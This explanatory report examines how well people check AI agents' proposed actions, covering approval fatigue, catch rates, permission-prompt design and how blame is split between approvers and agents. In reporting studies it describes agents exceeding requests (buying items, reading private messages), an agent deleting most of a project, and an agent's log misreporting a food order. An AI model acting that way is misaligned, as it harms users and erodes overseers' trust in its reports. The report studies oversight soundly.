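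Citations can also lead people to accept a wrong answer. The physicians in Chanda's study kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one citation supported the system's wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The study didn't assign citations at random, so some of this gap may come from harder questions, or from physicians who already found the answer convincing and then read the source generously. Still, an approver who reads and believes the agent's evidence has done more checking than one who ignores it, but can be just as wrong.

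The effort of rejecting advice also affects how often people follow it. Beck and colleagues required half of their workers to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. Those workers rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, because they also rejected fewer correct values, but this gain disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for differences between workers. The extra effort seems to have made people more likely to accept a suggestion whether or not it was correct. An approval screen that requires a reason for every rejection may have the same effect.

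Time pressure has a less consistent effect. Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half of the images, and the number of harmful switches was 19 of 280 both with and without it. But the mistakes were larger under the countdown, when estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it. The experts also gave the AI's prediction more weight when they had to hurry. Earlier studies conflict on whether hurried people rely on machines more or less, and a countdown does not closely reproduce the pressure of a long queue of cases.

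Experience generally makes people less dependent on the machine, as it did for the mammogram and aneurysm readers and for Rosbach's pathologists. But bad advice can reduce skilled people's accuracy more. Roy and colleagues describe an older analysis of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. A company that assigns its best engineer to approve an agent's actions can't assume that the engineer will judge as well after seeing the agent's proposal as they would unaided.

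Attitudes toward AI may matter as much as skill. In Beck's experiment, workers who had expressed doubts about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate than enthusiasts because they missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. If most of a company's approvers chose to use agents, they may catch a smaller share of errors than the general public would.

There is less evidence about the effect of stakes. Beck and colleagues offered some workers a 75 pence bonus for finishing in the top 10%, which made no meaningful difference. But that is a weak incentive, and no incentive would help a worker who didn't understand the emissions rules. Ziadeh and Knoche's comparison of crowd workers with experts suggests that caring about the result matters, but the two groups differ in knowledge as well as motivation.

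The attention account predicts that people will check a machine less as it becomes more reliable. Zhao and colleagues argued the same about drivers of self-driving cars. The experiments haven't tested this well. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, which had no noticeable effect on how workers treated the next seven, but three examples may be too few to create a habit. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, but no comparison group saw wrong suggestions earlier. Neither experiment can show how carefully someone checks a proposal after approving a thousand sound ones in a row.

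Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* also found that people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. An ordinary approval prompt always shows the proposal first. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance, according to the studies in *Trusting the Tool*, but for approvals this can mean the user does much of the agent's work, such as listing the branches to delete before seeing the agent's list.

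### When following the machine is reasonable

Deferring to a machine is sometimes the right choice. In Chanda's study, the system was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians who always accepted its answer would have done better than the 82.6% they achieved with their own judgement. But they would also have given up a right answer 48 times instead of 17, making nearly three times as many of the errors that researchers call automation bias.

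Even the physicians' trust in citations looks sensible, because it helped about six times as often as it hurt. When they thought a citation supported the system, following the system corrected 93 wrong answers and made 15 right ones wrong.

According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* similarly argued that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two together. Bokov and colleagues cite a randomised trial of patient-care decisions in which physicians with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone.

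The arithmetic is less favourable to deference when errors are costly. Suppose 2% of an agent's proposals are bad, and an approver who checks carefully would object to 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the sound ones. In 1,000 proposals, they would object to 16 bad ones and 98 sound ones, so any particular objection has only a 14% chance of being correct. Let *L* be the cost of carrying out a bad proposal and *K* the cost of refusing a sound one. With *b*, *c* and *f* again standing for the share of bad proposals, the catch rate and the rate of false rejections, acting on these objections pays only if

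*bcL* > (1 − *b*)*fK*,

which here means that *L* must be more than about six times *K*. If a bad action costs five times as much as a mistaken refusal, the approver should let all 20 bad proposals through, including the 16 that look wrong to them. If it costs 50 times as much, they should refuse whatever looks wrong, and four bad proposals will still get through because the check can't detect them.

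Checking also takes time. Suppose a bad action takes ten hours to repair and a mistaken refusal wastes five minutes. Checking a proposal then saves about nine minutes on average, not counting the time the check takes. If the agent improves until only 0.2% of its proposals are bad, the saving falls to about 28 seconds. An approver who used to spend three minutes on each proposal and now spends ten seconds may be responding correctly to a better agent. They will also miss more of the remaining errors, and each miss will look careless afterwards.

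A single approved error is therefore poor evidence of negligence, though it is better evidence if the error was easy to see. Most of Beck's workers missed the errors that depended on the emissions rules, so we can infer almost nothing about a person from one such miss. Missing a confused digit is stronger evidence because workers caught 82% of those, but people who were looking for mistakes still missed the other 18%. Repeatedly missing obvious errors in actions with serious consequences would be much stronger evidence.

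Reasonable deference has limits, especially for someone whose job is to catch errors. A physician who consults a system wants the right answer, and it doesn't matter much who supplies it. An approver who accepts everything from an agent that is right 98% of the time will also be right 98% of the time, but will catch none of the agent's errors. If accepting everything is the best policy, the organisation could remove the approval step.

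Basing trust on an average is also risky. The system in Chanda's study correctly answered 93% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated it saw a supporting citation, and 66% of the others. An agent's record may be similarly uneven, and a user who has watched it read files without errors for a month has learned very little about whether to let it delete them.

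## How well people check the actions AI agents propose

When Anthropic introduced an automated checker to replace most of Claude Code's permission prompts, it reported that users accept 93% of them. Salerno and colleagues cite this figure as an example of approval fatigue. Fatigue may well contribute, but the acceptance rate alone can't show whether users are missing bad proposals or mostly seeing sound ones. The same is true of the 97% in Anthropic's later announcement.

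In Yan's permission study, participants who had to decide on every action allowed 94.1% of the actions their task required and 40.3% of those that went beyond it. If 2% of an agent's proposals went beyond the request, people who behaved this way would approve 93.0% of all proposals and stop about 60% of the bad ones. If they treated sound proposals the same way but approved every bad one, they would approve 94.2% overall. If they refused every bad one, they would approve 92.2%. So when bad proposals are this rare, catching all of them instead of none lowers the approval rate by only two percentage points. A small change in how often people refuse sound proposals would hide that difference.

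The 93% is also an average over users who may behave very differently. It would be the same if 65% of prompts went to users who approve everything without reading it and 35% went to users who refuse one in five. It covers only the actions that triggered a prompt. Users can turn prompts off altogether, or they can save rules that allow certain commands without asking, and these rules remove some of the easiest approvals from the count.

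### What changes as users gain experience

Experienced users turn off permission prompts more often, but they also interrupt the agent more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval, where the agent never stops for permission, in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping), and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

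Anthropic interprets this as people changing strategy, from approving each step to watching for trouble. This is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean more caught errors. Someone on auto-approval has no prompt to refuse, so their objections appear in the log as interruptions instead of refusals. People also interrupt for many reasons. When Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions, it found that in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

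Interrupting an agent also only helps with mistakes that take a while to make. An agent can delete a set of shared branches in a single turn, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

The comparison doesn't show that experience makes people check less, either. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted agents more from the start, while more cautious people stopped using the tool. And because Claude Code asks for approval by default, some of the increase may just come from people finding the setting they already wanted.

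A catch rate calculated from approval prompts leaves out much of what experienced users do with agents. These prompts may also be less common when the work is harder to judge. On Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies use its models, 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones.

### Approving more than the user asked for

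Yan could measure catch rates directly because the study's proposals were scripted. One group of 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions in the simulated day. Another 44 decided on ten actions that a model had flagged, including all seven overreaching ones. Another 35 wrote standing rules and decided only on the actions those rules didn't settle.

| Overreaching action | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people asked about flagged actions | Approved by people asked under their own rules |
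|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
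| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who faced all 18 prompts refused most of the overreaching actions and allowed nearly all of the required ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

Some of the approvals in the table are hard to count as mistakes. Nobody asked the assistant to call the airport, but it's difficult to see who the call would harm. It accounts for 30 of the 96 approvals in the first group, and without it the overall rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%.

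Even the other approvals may have been deliberate. Yan's participants played the part of the user, and a user who sees an offer of $12 travel insurance may decide they want it. The agent still went beyond the request, so the proposal counts against it, but the user has widened their own request rather than missed an error. An employee who approves purchases for an employer usually can't widen the request. An operator could separate missed errors from changes of mind by asking users afterwards whether they wanted each action.

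The 66.8% for rule-writers is partly a selection effect. They saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask", so the figure excludes those most opposed to an action, who had chosen "never". If we include the 31 overreaching actions that "never" rules blocked and the 15 that "allow" rules let through, 148 of the 245 overreaching actions ran. That rate of 60% is still well above the 40% for people who were asked about everything.

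The study can't explain the rest of the gap. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already done the screening. They don't seem to have rushed, since they took about nine seconds per prompt. Before the task, participants had said which example actions an assistant should never take. Rule-writers still approved 24 of the 56 prompts they later saw for overreaching actions that matched an example they had ruled out. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or they may have approved actions they would normally object to.

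Yan also recruited extra rule-writers late in the study, without random assignment, to bring that group closer in size to the others. These late recruits didn't create the gap between rule-writers and people asked about everything. Rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach among the 94 originally randomised participants, and 20 points less in the full sample. Only 16 of the 94 were rule-writers, so the 25-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 40 points.

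The 40.3% figure could be too high or too low for real use. No real money or messages were at stake, which may have made people careless. But 39% of the day's actions were overreaching, which probably kept people more alert than they would be if only one proposal in fifty were bad. Sessions also averaged about 11 minutes, too short to show how months of prompts affect attention.

### Accepting work that looks finished

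*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of approval, in which a programmer decides whether an agent's finished code is ready to hand off. The 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a bug that made the automated checks fail, and one with a silent defect, a bug the checks didn't detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

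Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had turned out, and one participant said this made them suspect a trap. The first-round figure therefore probably better reflects how well people check when they have no recent reason to be suspicious, although people wearing eye-tracking glasses in a laboratory may be more careful than usual.

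Suspicion may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task where the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people had the second order, so the exact rate is unreliable. But if the pattern is real, an approver's catch rate depends on how recently they saw the agent fail, and will tend to be low with an agent that rarely fails. That would fit the attention-based explanation of automation bias.

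Participants' confidence was almost useless for judging whether they had caught a silent defect. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time went to repairing the defect after finding it, so they may not have spent nearly twice as long looking.

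Asking people how thoroughly they checked works better than asking how confident they are, if we compare each person's answer with their usual answers. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they fixed. Comparing ratings between people was much less useful, because those who generally rated themselves highly weren't reliably more thorough.

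Clearer records of an agent's work can also make people more confident without helping them catch more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. They reviewed work by Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and leaves a trace of its steps.

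In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of those six users noticed.

The second study tested shorter summaries of the trace. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the flowchart result may be lower because its tasks were harder. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes the process prominent while hiding mistakes within each step.

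In the third study, the researchers compared the full trace alone with the full trace plus the list of requirements and assumptions. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one. The reported figures imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. Participants found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average compared with 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in the share of wrong answers caught, but the study gives no reason to expect one.

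### Why errors get past the approver

An approver can miss an error because they didn't look, because they looked but couldn't recognize it, or because the screen didn't show enough for anyone to recognize it. A log of approvals contains the same entry in each case. The bad proposal always counts against the agent, but whether the miss counts against the approver depends on the cause.

Skipped review is common in public reports of coding agents misusing files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 such reports, which included agents overwriting, deleting and leaking files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run without review, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, with a few in both groups. The underlying model was a cause in 168 reports and the software that runs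 its commands in 218, so many of the failures had more than one cause.

These counts don't measure how often approval fails, since public reports rarely include errors that approvers caught. The 290 reports also include 83 about security weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

Practitioners' accounts suggest that skipping prompts is common in everyday work too. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver. People may overstate their care in a survey, so they probably check requests less carefully than they reported.

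But in the same survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Someone who approves file reads without looking may still check a deletion carefully. An operator who wants to know whether approvers check requests should therefore measure this separately for actions that can do damage.

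If the approver ignored a readable prompt, the miss belongs in their record, along with the number of prompts they received, because checking 400 prompts a day is a different job from checking 20. If the action ran under auto-approval, there was no prompt to miss, so the record should instead show the decision to turn off prompts and who made it. In a company, that may be a manager rather than the person using the agent.

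### When the approver looks and still can't tell

Most of the misses in Dissanayake and colleagues' study came from participants who did look. The researchers traced what participants did in every task with a silent defect and accounted for all 43 misses.

| What the participant did | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required automated checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
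| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

One task asked for a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could spend several minutes testing the code in good faith, by rerunning the supplied example or running a sensible test with a cancelled charge, and still miss the defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should then be zero.

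The 23 general checks are the hardest to classify. Some of those participants may not have been seriously looking for defects, and others may not have known what to test. The share of silent defects fixed rose with skill, from 16.7% for beginners to 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Fix rates also varied by task, from 75% in the refund task to 8% in the hardest.

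Misses like these belong in the approver's catch rate because they help predict what the approver will miss next time. But they are weak evidence of carelessness, and telling the approver to pay more attention probably won't help much. An operator would do better to find an approver who knows the subject or add an automated test for that type of error. It also makes sense to keep separate catch rates for different types of error.

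Participants were about 91% likely to make extra checks in both rounds. They fixed more defects in the second round because they aimed their checks better and more often understood what they found. An operator who recorded only whether the approver ran a test would have seen no improvement.

### When the screen shows too little

Even a careful expert has little chance of judging some permission prompts correctly. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a dense line of chained shell commands, and the user's answer allowed all later uses of the same editing command without another prompt. A short command can be just as hard to judge. Approving "python3 setup.py" permits whatever code the file contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

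In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only a short description approved bad proposals 66 times out of 120. Adding the exact command cut this to 52, and adding the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps cut it to 39. With the fullest display, there were 29 bad approvals, and the median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for the short description.

The remaining 29 approvals are harder to attribute to the display. Seven of them, out of 40 opportunities, were for violations evident from the proposal itself, such as sending something to a prohibited recipient. When the problem depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad proposals with the fullest display and 7 of 30 with the plain log. They had all the facts in both cases, so this looks more like a failure to work out what the facts meant.

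When the approval screen leaves out the decisive fact, the miss belongs in a separate record for the screen or the company that designed it. If these cases were dropped, a company with very poor prompts could report an excellent catch rate based on the few errors its approvers could see.

Some screens show approvers false information. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, the agent's log listed three items added to a food order, but the cart contained only two. The participant believed the log. The agent made two errors, getting the order wrong and then misreporting it. The browser view showed the real cart, so the participant could have caught the problem, but only by doubting a clear statement in the log. It seems fair to record both errors for the agent and a miss for the approver, with a note that the log was misleading.

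### Telling the causes apart

An operator can investigate an important miss by showing the same proposal to several new reviewers. If most of them catch the problem on the original screen, the first approver probably wasn't paying attention or lacked the skill. If they catch it only when they see the full history, the screen caused the miss. If most of them miss it even then, the error is hard to detect. In Hossain and colleagues' results, over half of the misses with the short description seem to come from missing or badly arranged information, which gives a rough idea of how often the screen is the cause.

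Activity logs are a poor substitute for this test. Keystroke rates and mouse movement didn't distinguish the programmers who fixed silent defects from those who missed them. The successful programmers spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% for the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Decision times are conclusive only in extreme cases. Someone who approves a long script in one second can't have read it, but someone who takes a minute may have been answering email.

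The causes also affect one another. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts push people towards always allowing actions. An approver who has learned from hundreds of prompts that reading them reveals nothing may ignore one that would have revealed a problem. That miss still counts as the approver's when predicting the next one, but better prompts may do more than a reprimand to prevent another.

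One of the reports in their collection shows that a user's decision can come well before the damage it allows. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, turned off its delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The deletion counts as the agent's error. The user's record should show one decision to remove a safeguard, which made sense for the duplicates but remained in effect after they were gone.

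## How observers and investigators assign blame in practice

A harmful action usually enters a record only after someone writes an account of it, and that person already knows the outcome. If a company splits each error between agent and approver according to the blame its reviewers assign, the reviewers' habits of judgement affect the agent's reliability figures. Suppose reviewers assign approvers half the responsibility for 100 approved errors, so that 50 errors count against the agent. If they instead assign approvers 60% just because the other party is a machine, only 40 count against the agent, and its error rate falls by a fifth even though the agent hasn't changed.

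Rule D counts every bad proposal against the agent, which leaves reviewers less discretion. But they still have to decide whether a deletion was a bad proposal or a fair reading of a vague request, so it matters whether they judge people and machines by the same standard.

### What experiments find about shared blame

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 participants. Everyone read about a bank team that had made a mistake with loans. The team consisted of a person and a partner, which was an AI system for about half of the participants and a human colleague for the rest. Participants weren't told which member had caused the mistake. They divided responsibility between the person and the partner on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher number put more of it on the person.

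| Participants | Mistake | Who the person was | Person's share with a human partner | Person's share with an AI partner | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 40.8 | 47.8 | 0.24 |
| 602, split between two mistakes | Falsified financial information | Someone else | 51.4 | 64.6 | 0.71 |
| | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 | 0.60 |
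| 296 | Loans too large to repay | The participant | 48.5 | 58.9 | 0.52 |
| 601, split between two viewpoints | Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 | 0.40 |
| | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 45.3 | 55.6 | 0.46 |

The effect size *d* is the gap divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The paper also gives a gap of 14 points for the falsified information, but 13 fits its other statistics.

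In every comparison, people assigned more responsibility to a person working with an AI than to one working with a colleague, even when they imagined themselves in that role. In the first experiment, though, participants paired with an AI still gave it slightly more than half of the responsibility. Their answers also varied more than those of participants paired with a colleague, with a standard deviation of 33 points against 24. Two reviewers could therefore divide responsibility for the same incident very differently, which is a problem for anyone keeping a record, even if the average is fair.

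The researchers argue that people see the AI as less free to choose, so they treat the decision as the human's. In the second experiment, the averages differed by 12 points, and differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of them. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to fit. Neither feeling threatened by the AI nor beliefs about whether it had a mind accounted for the effect.

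Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as the right answer, since the scenarios gave no reason to blame either member. That seems too strict, because an employee and a piece of software aren't interchangeable in the way two employees with the same job are, and a reader may reasonably assume that the employee could overrule the software. In a real review, that assumption may be false, but an investigator can check it.

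When the AI visibly chooses how to do the harm, people hold it more responsible than the user. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five experiments about an AI that hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user asked only for money and the AI decided to steal it. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI 79.5 and the user 50.9 for causing the loss, and 73.7 and 49.7 for blame. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI, at 82.0 to 62.2.

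The researchers then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Comparing the two sets of ratings shows how people judged a human and an AI for the same behaviour.

| What the party did | Causal rating if human | Causal rating if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 82.0 | 56.3 |
| Carried out an order to hack | 84.4 | 62.2 |
| Asked only for money | 50.9 | 27.4 |
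| Was asked for money and chose to hack | 92.7 | 79.5 |

The human's rating is 13 to 26 points higher in every row. Different people gave the original and the swapped ratings, and the second group was older on average, so the exact gaps are uncertain. People may also have doubted the AI's influence because an AI ordering a person to rob a bank is a strange scenario. But the direction of the gap agrees with the bank-loan experiments.

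How an incident report describes the AI also seems to affect how people judge the user. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, the user who had asked only for money got a causal rating of 25.0 instead of 50.9, despite having done the same thing. Adding the company that developed the AI also lowered the user's ratings, but barely changed the AI's. A review template with separate boxes for the model, the tools and the developer could therefore lead reviewers to judge users less harshly than a template with a single box for "AI".

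In both sets of experiments, people judged invented cases at no cost to themselves. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) used real money. Some participants chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a climate charity. Some of them first read advice written by a person or by GPT-4. A separate group of 633 evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each choice, and each point spent took three from the chooser.

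Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice, compared with 4.35 when a human had advised it and 4.33 when an AI had. Advice to be selfish therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from a human or an AI. The experiment was large enough that a difference of more than about a third of a point between the two sources is unlikely. Evaluators punished people who ignored advice to be generous more than they punished people who had no advice, again with no clear difference between human and AI advice.

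The evaluators assigned more responsibility to someone who followed selfish AI advice (64%) than to someone who followed selfish human advice (62%). Leib and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison as a hypothesis test, and a difference of two percentage points is very small.

### How far the results conflict

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a person's share of the responsibility when working with an AI partner to their share when working with a human one. Carro and Lagnado compared the person's share to the AI's in the same incident. A user can get less blame than the AI and still get more than they would have with a human partner.

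Perceived autonomy could explain much of both results. People seem to assume that the human was in charge when they aren't told who decided what, but they hold the AI more responsible when told that it picked the method. Leib's decision-makers knew exactly what they were choosing, so evaluators had little need to make assumptions, which may be why the source of the advice hardly mattered.

The evidence is mixed. Carro and Lagnado list earlier studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than humans, and one in which they blamed a farm robot less than a person for the same decision. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* cites growing evidence that people who use AI feel less responsible for the consequences, whereas Nyilasy's participants took on more responsibility when they imagined having an AI partner. Imagining an investigation may feel very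 different from doing routine approvals. If both findings hold at work, approvers would feel less responsible while checking and get more of the blame afterwards.

None of these experiments tested an approval step. In Carro and Lagnado's study, the user either ordered the hacking or never knew about it, while an approver sees the method the agent chose and allows it. People might treat approval as an order or as a supervision mistake. The participants were also members of the public reading short stories, while a professional investigator with a full log has less to infer.

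A company could cheaply test its own reviewers by giving half of them a report of an AI agent's error that a human approved, and the other half the same report with the agent described as a junior colleague. If the two groups assign the approver different shares of the blame, the reviewers are responding to the label. Before assigning blame, reviewers could also record who chose the action, what the approver's screen showed and whether the approver could refuse.

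### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for its failures, despite having little control over the system. She called this a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas blaming the nearest person harms them and protects the technology's reputation.

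One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the command to close, so the operators believed it was shut. An approver is in much the same position when the screen says "remove stale branches" but the agent deletes something else.

Employees can be blamed for a system's decision without having approved anything. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a study by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee, who interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management. In some jobs, the system made the decision, such as refusing a loan, and the worker had to explain it to the customer. One worker said the system "kind of leaves us in the dark". The researchers chose the interviews for contrast and spoke only to workers, so they can't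 say how common this is. A complaint about a refused loan would probably name the worker who delivered the news, so a company that counted complaints by employee would be measuring the software's decisions rather than the employee's.

Elish's "crumple zone" label fits when the blame is out of proportion to what the person could have seen or changed. It does not fit an approver who ignored a clear prompt with time to read it, because that person had a good deal of control and the label would hide a real mistake. Applying it therefore requires the same facts as any other account of the error.

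### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. A safety driver was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* treats the crash as a case in which nobody could name a single culprit. However, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded in its 2019 report that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

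The investigators also found serious faults in the software. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its design didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software recognised an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any response, to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms.

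Other decisions by Uber made the driver's attention more important. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with that braking on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It could review video of its drivers but rarely did. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

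Arizona held only the driver criminally responsible. A prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. The state charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish's idea describes the prosecutions better than the investigation. The driver had no say over the one-second pause, the disabled brakes or the missing second person, yet she alone faced charges. But she could still brake, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so her inattention, though predictable, was a cause.

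In a reliability record, the crash counts in full against both the software and the driver, just as the branch deletion counts in full against both the agent and the approver. Uber's decisions belong in a third record, because they would have affected the next driver too. If a company had taken its figures from the criminal case, it would have recorded no failure by the software.

### Counting crashes without judging fault

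The driver in Tempe switched the software off by taking hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. A rule that assigned each crash to whoever was in control at impact would have assigned this one to her.

US regulators avoid this problem with a fixed time window. Since 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The driver-assistance systems it covers steer and control speed while a person supervises, so that person's job is similar to an approver's. A crash qualifies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, a driver-assistance crash must also have killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. Needing a tow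 is no longer enough to make a driver-assistance crash reportable.

In 2022, NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles and found that, on average, Autopilot had disengaged less than a second before impact. Counting only crashes with Autopilot on at impact could have excluded many of them. If a crash counts whenever the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, nobody has to decide whether the driver took over too late or the system disengaged too early, and a company can't remove a crash from the count by arguing that the driver was at fault.

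However, the count includes crashes the system had nothing to do with, such as when another car runs into the back of an assisted car waiting at a red light and an airbag inflates. It also excludes crashes the system contributed to if it switched off too long before the crash. For example, a crash won't count if it happens because the driver didn't notice that the assistance had stopped 40 seconds earlier. Dangerous moves that the driver corrects in time don't count either, so the number still depends on how good the drivers are, as it does under rule C.

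The order also doesn't collect the miles driven with each system, which anyone comparing crash rates would need. In the first release of data, covering about ten months to May 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 driver-assistance crashes and Honda for 90. NHTSA warned against ranking companies on these figures. A company that monitors its products poorly can look safer under this rule because it learns of fewer crashes. Tesla had many cars using the system, and its cars send back data automatically, so it learned of crashes that other manufacturers may never have heard about.

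A similar rule for AI agents would record every serious incident in which an agent had changed the affected files or accounts within a set window beforehand. It would include errors that a human had approved, and nobody would have to judge whether the approver should have noticed them. Choosing the window would be harder than it is for cars, because a crash happens within seconds of its cause, while a colleague may discover a deleted branch two weeks later. A longer window would also include more incidents that the agent didn't cause. If an agent changes something in a project on half of all days, at random, a one-day window would include about half of the incidents it had nothing to do with, and a two-week window would include nearly all of them.

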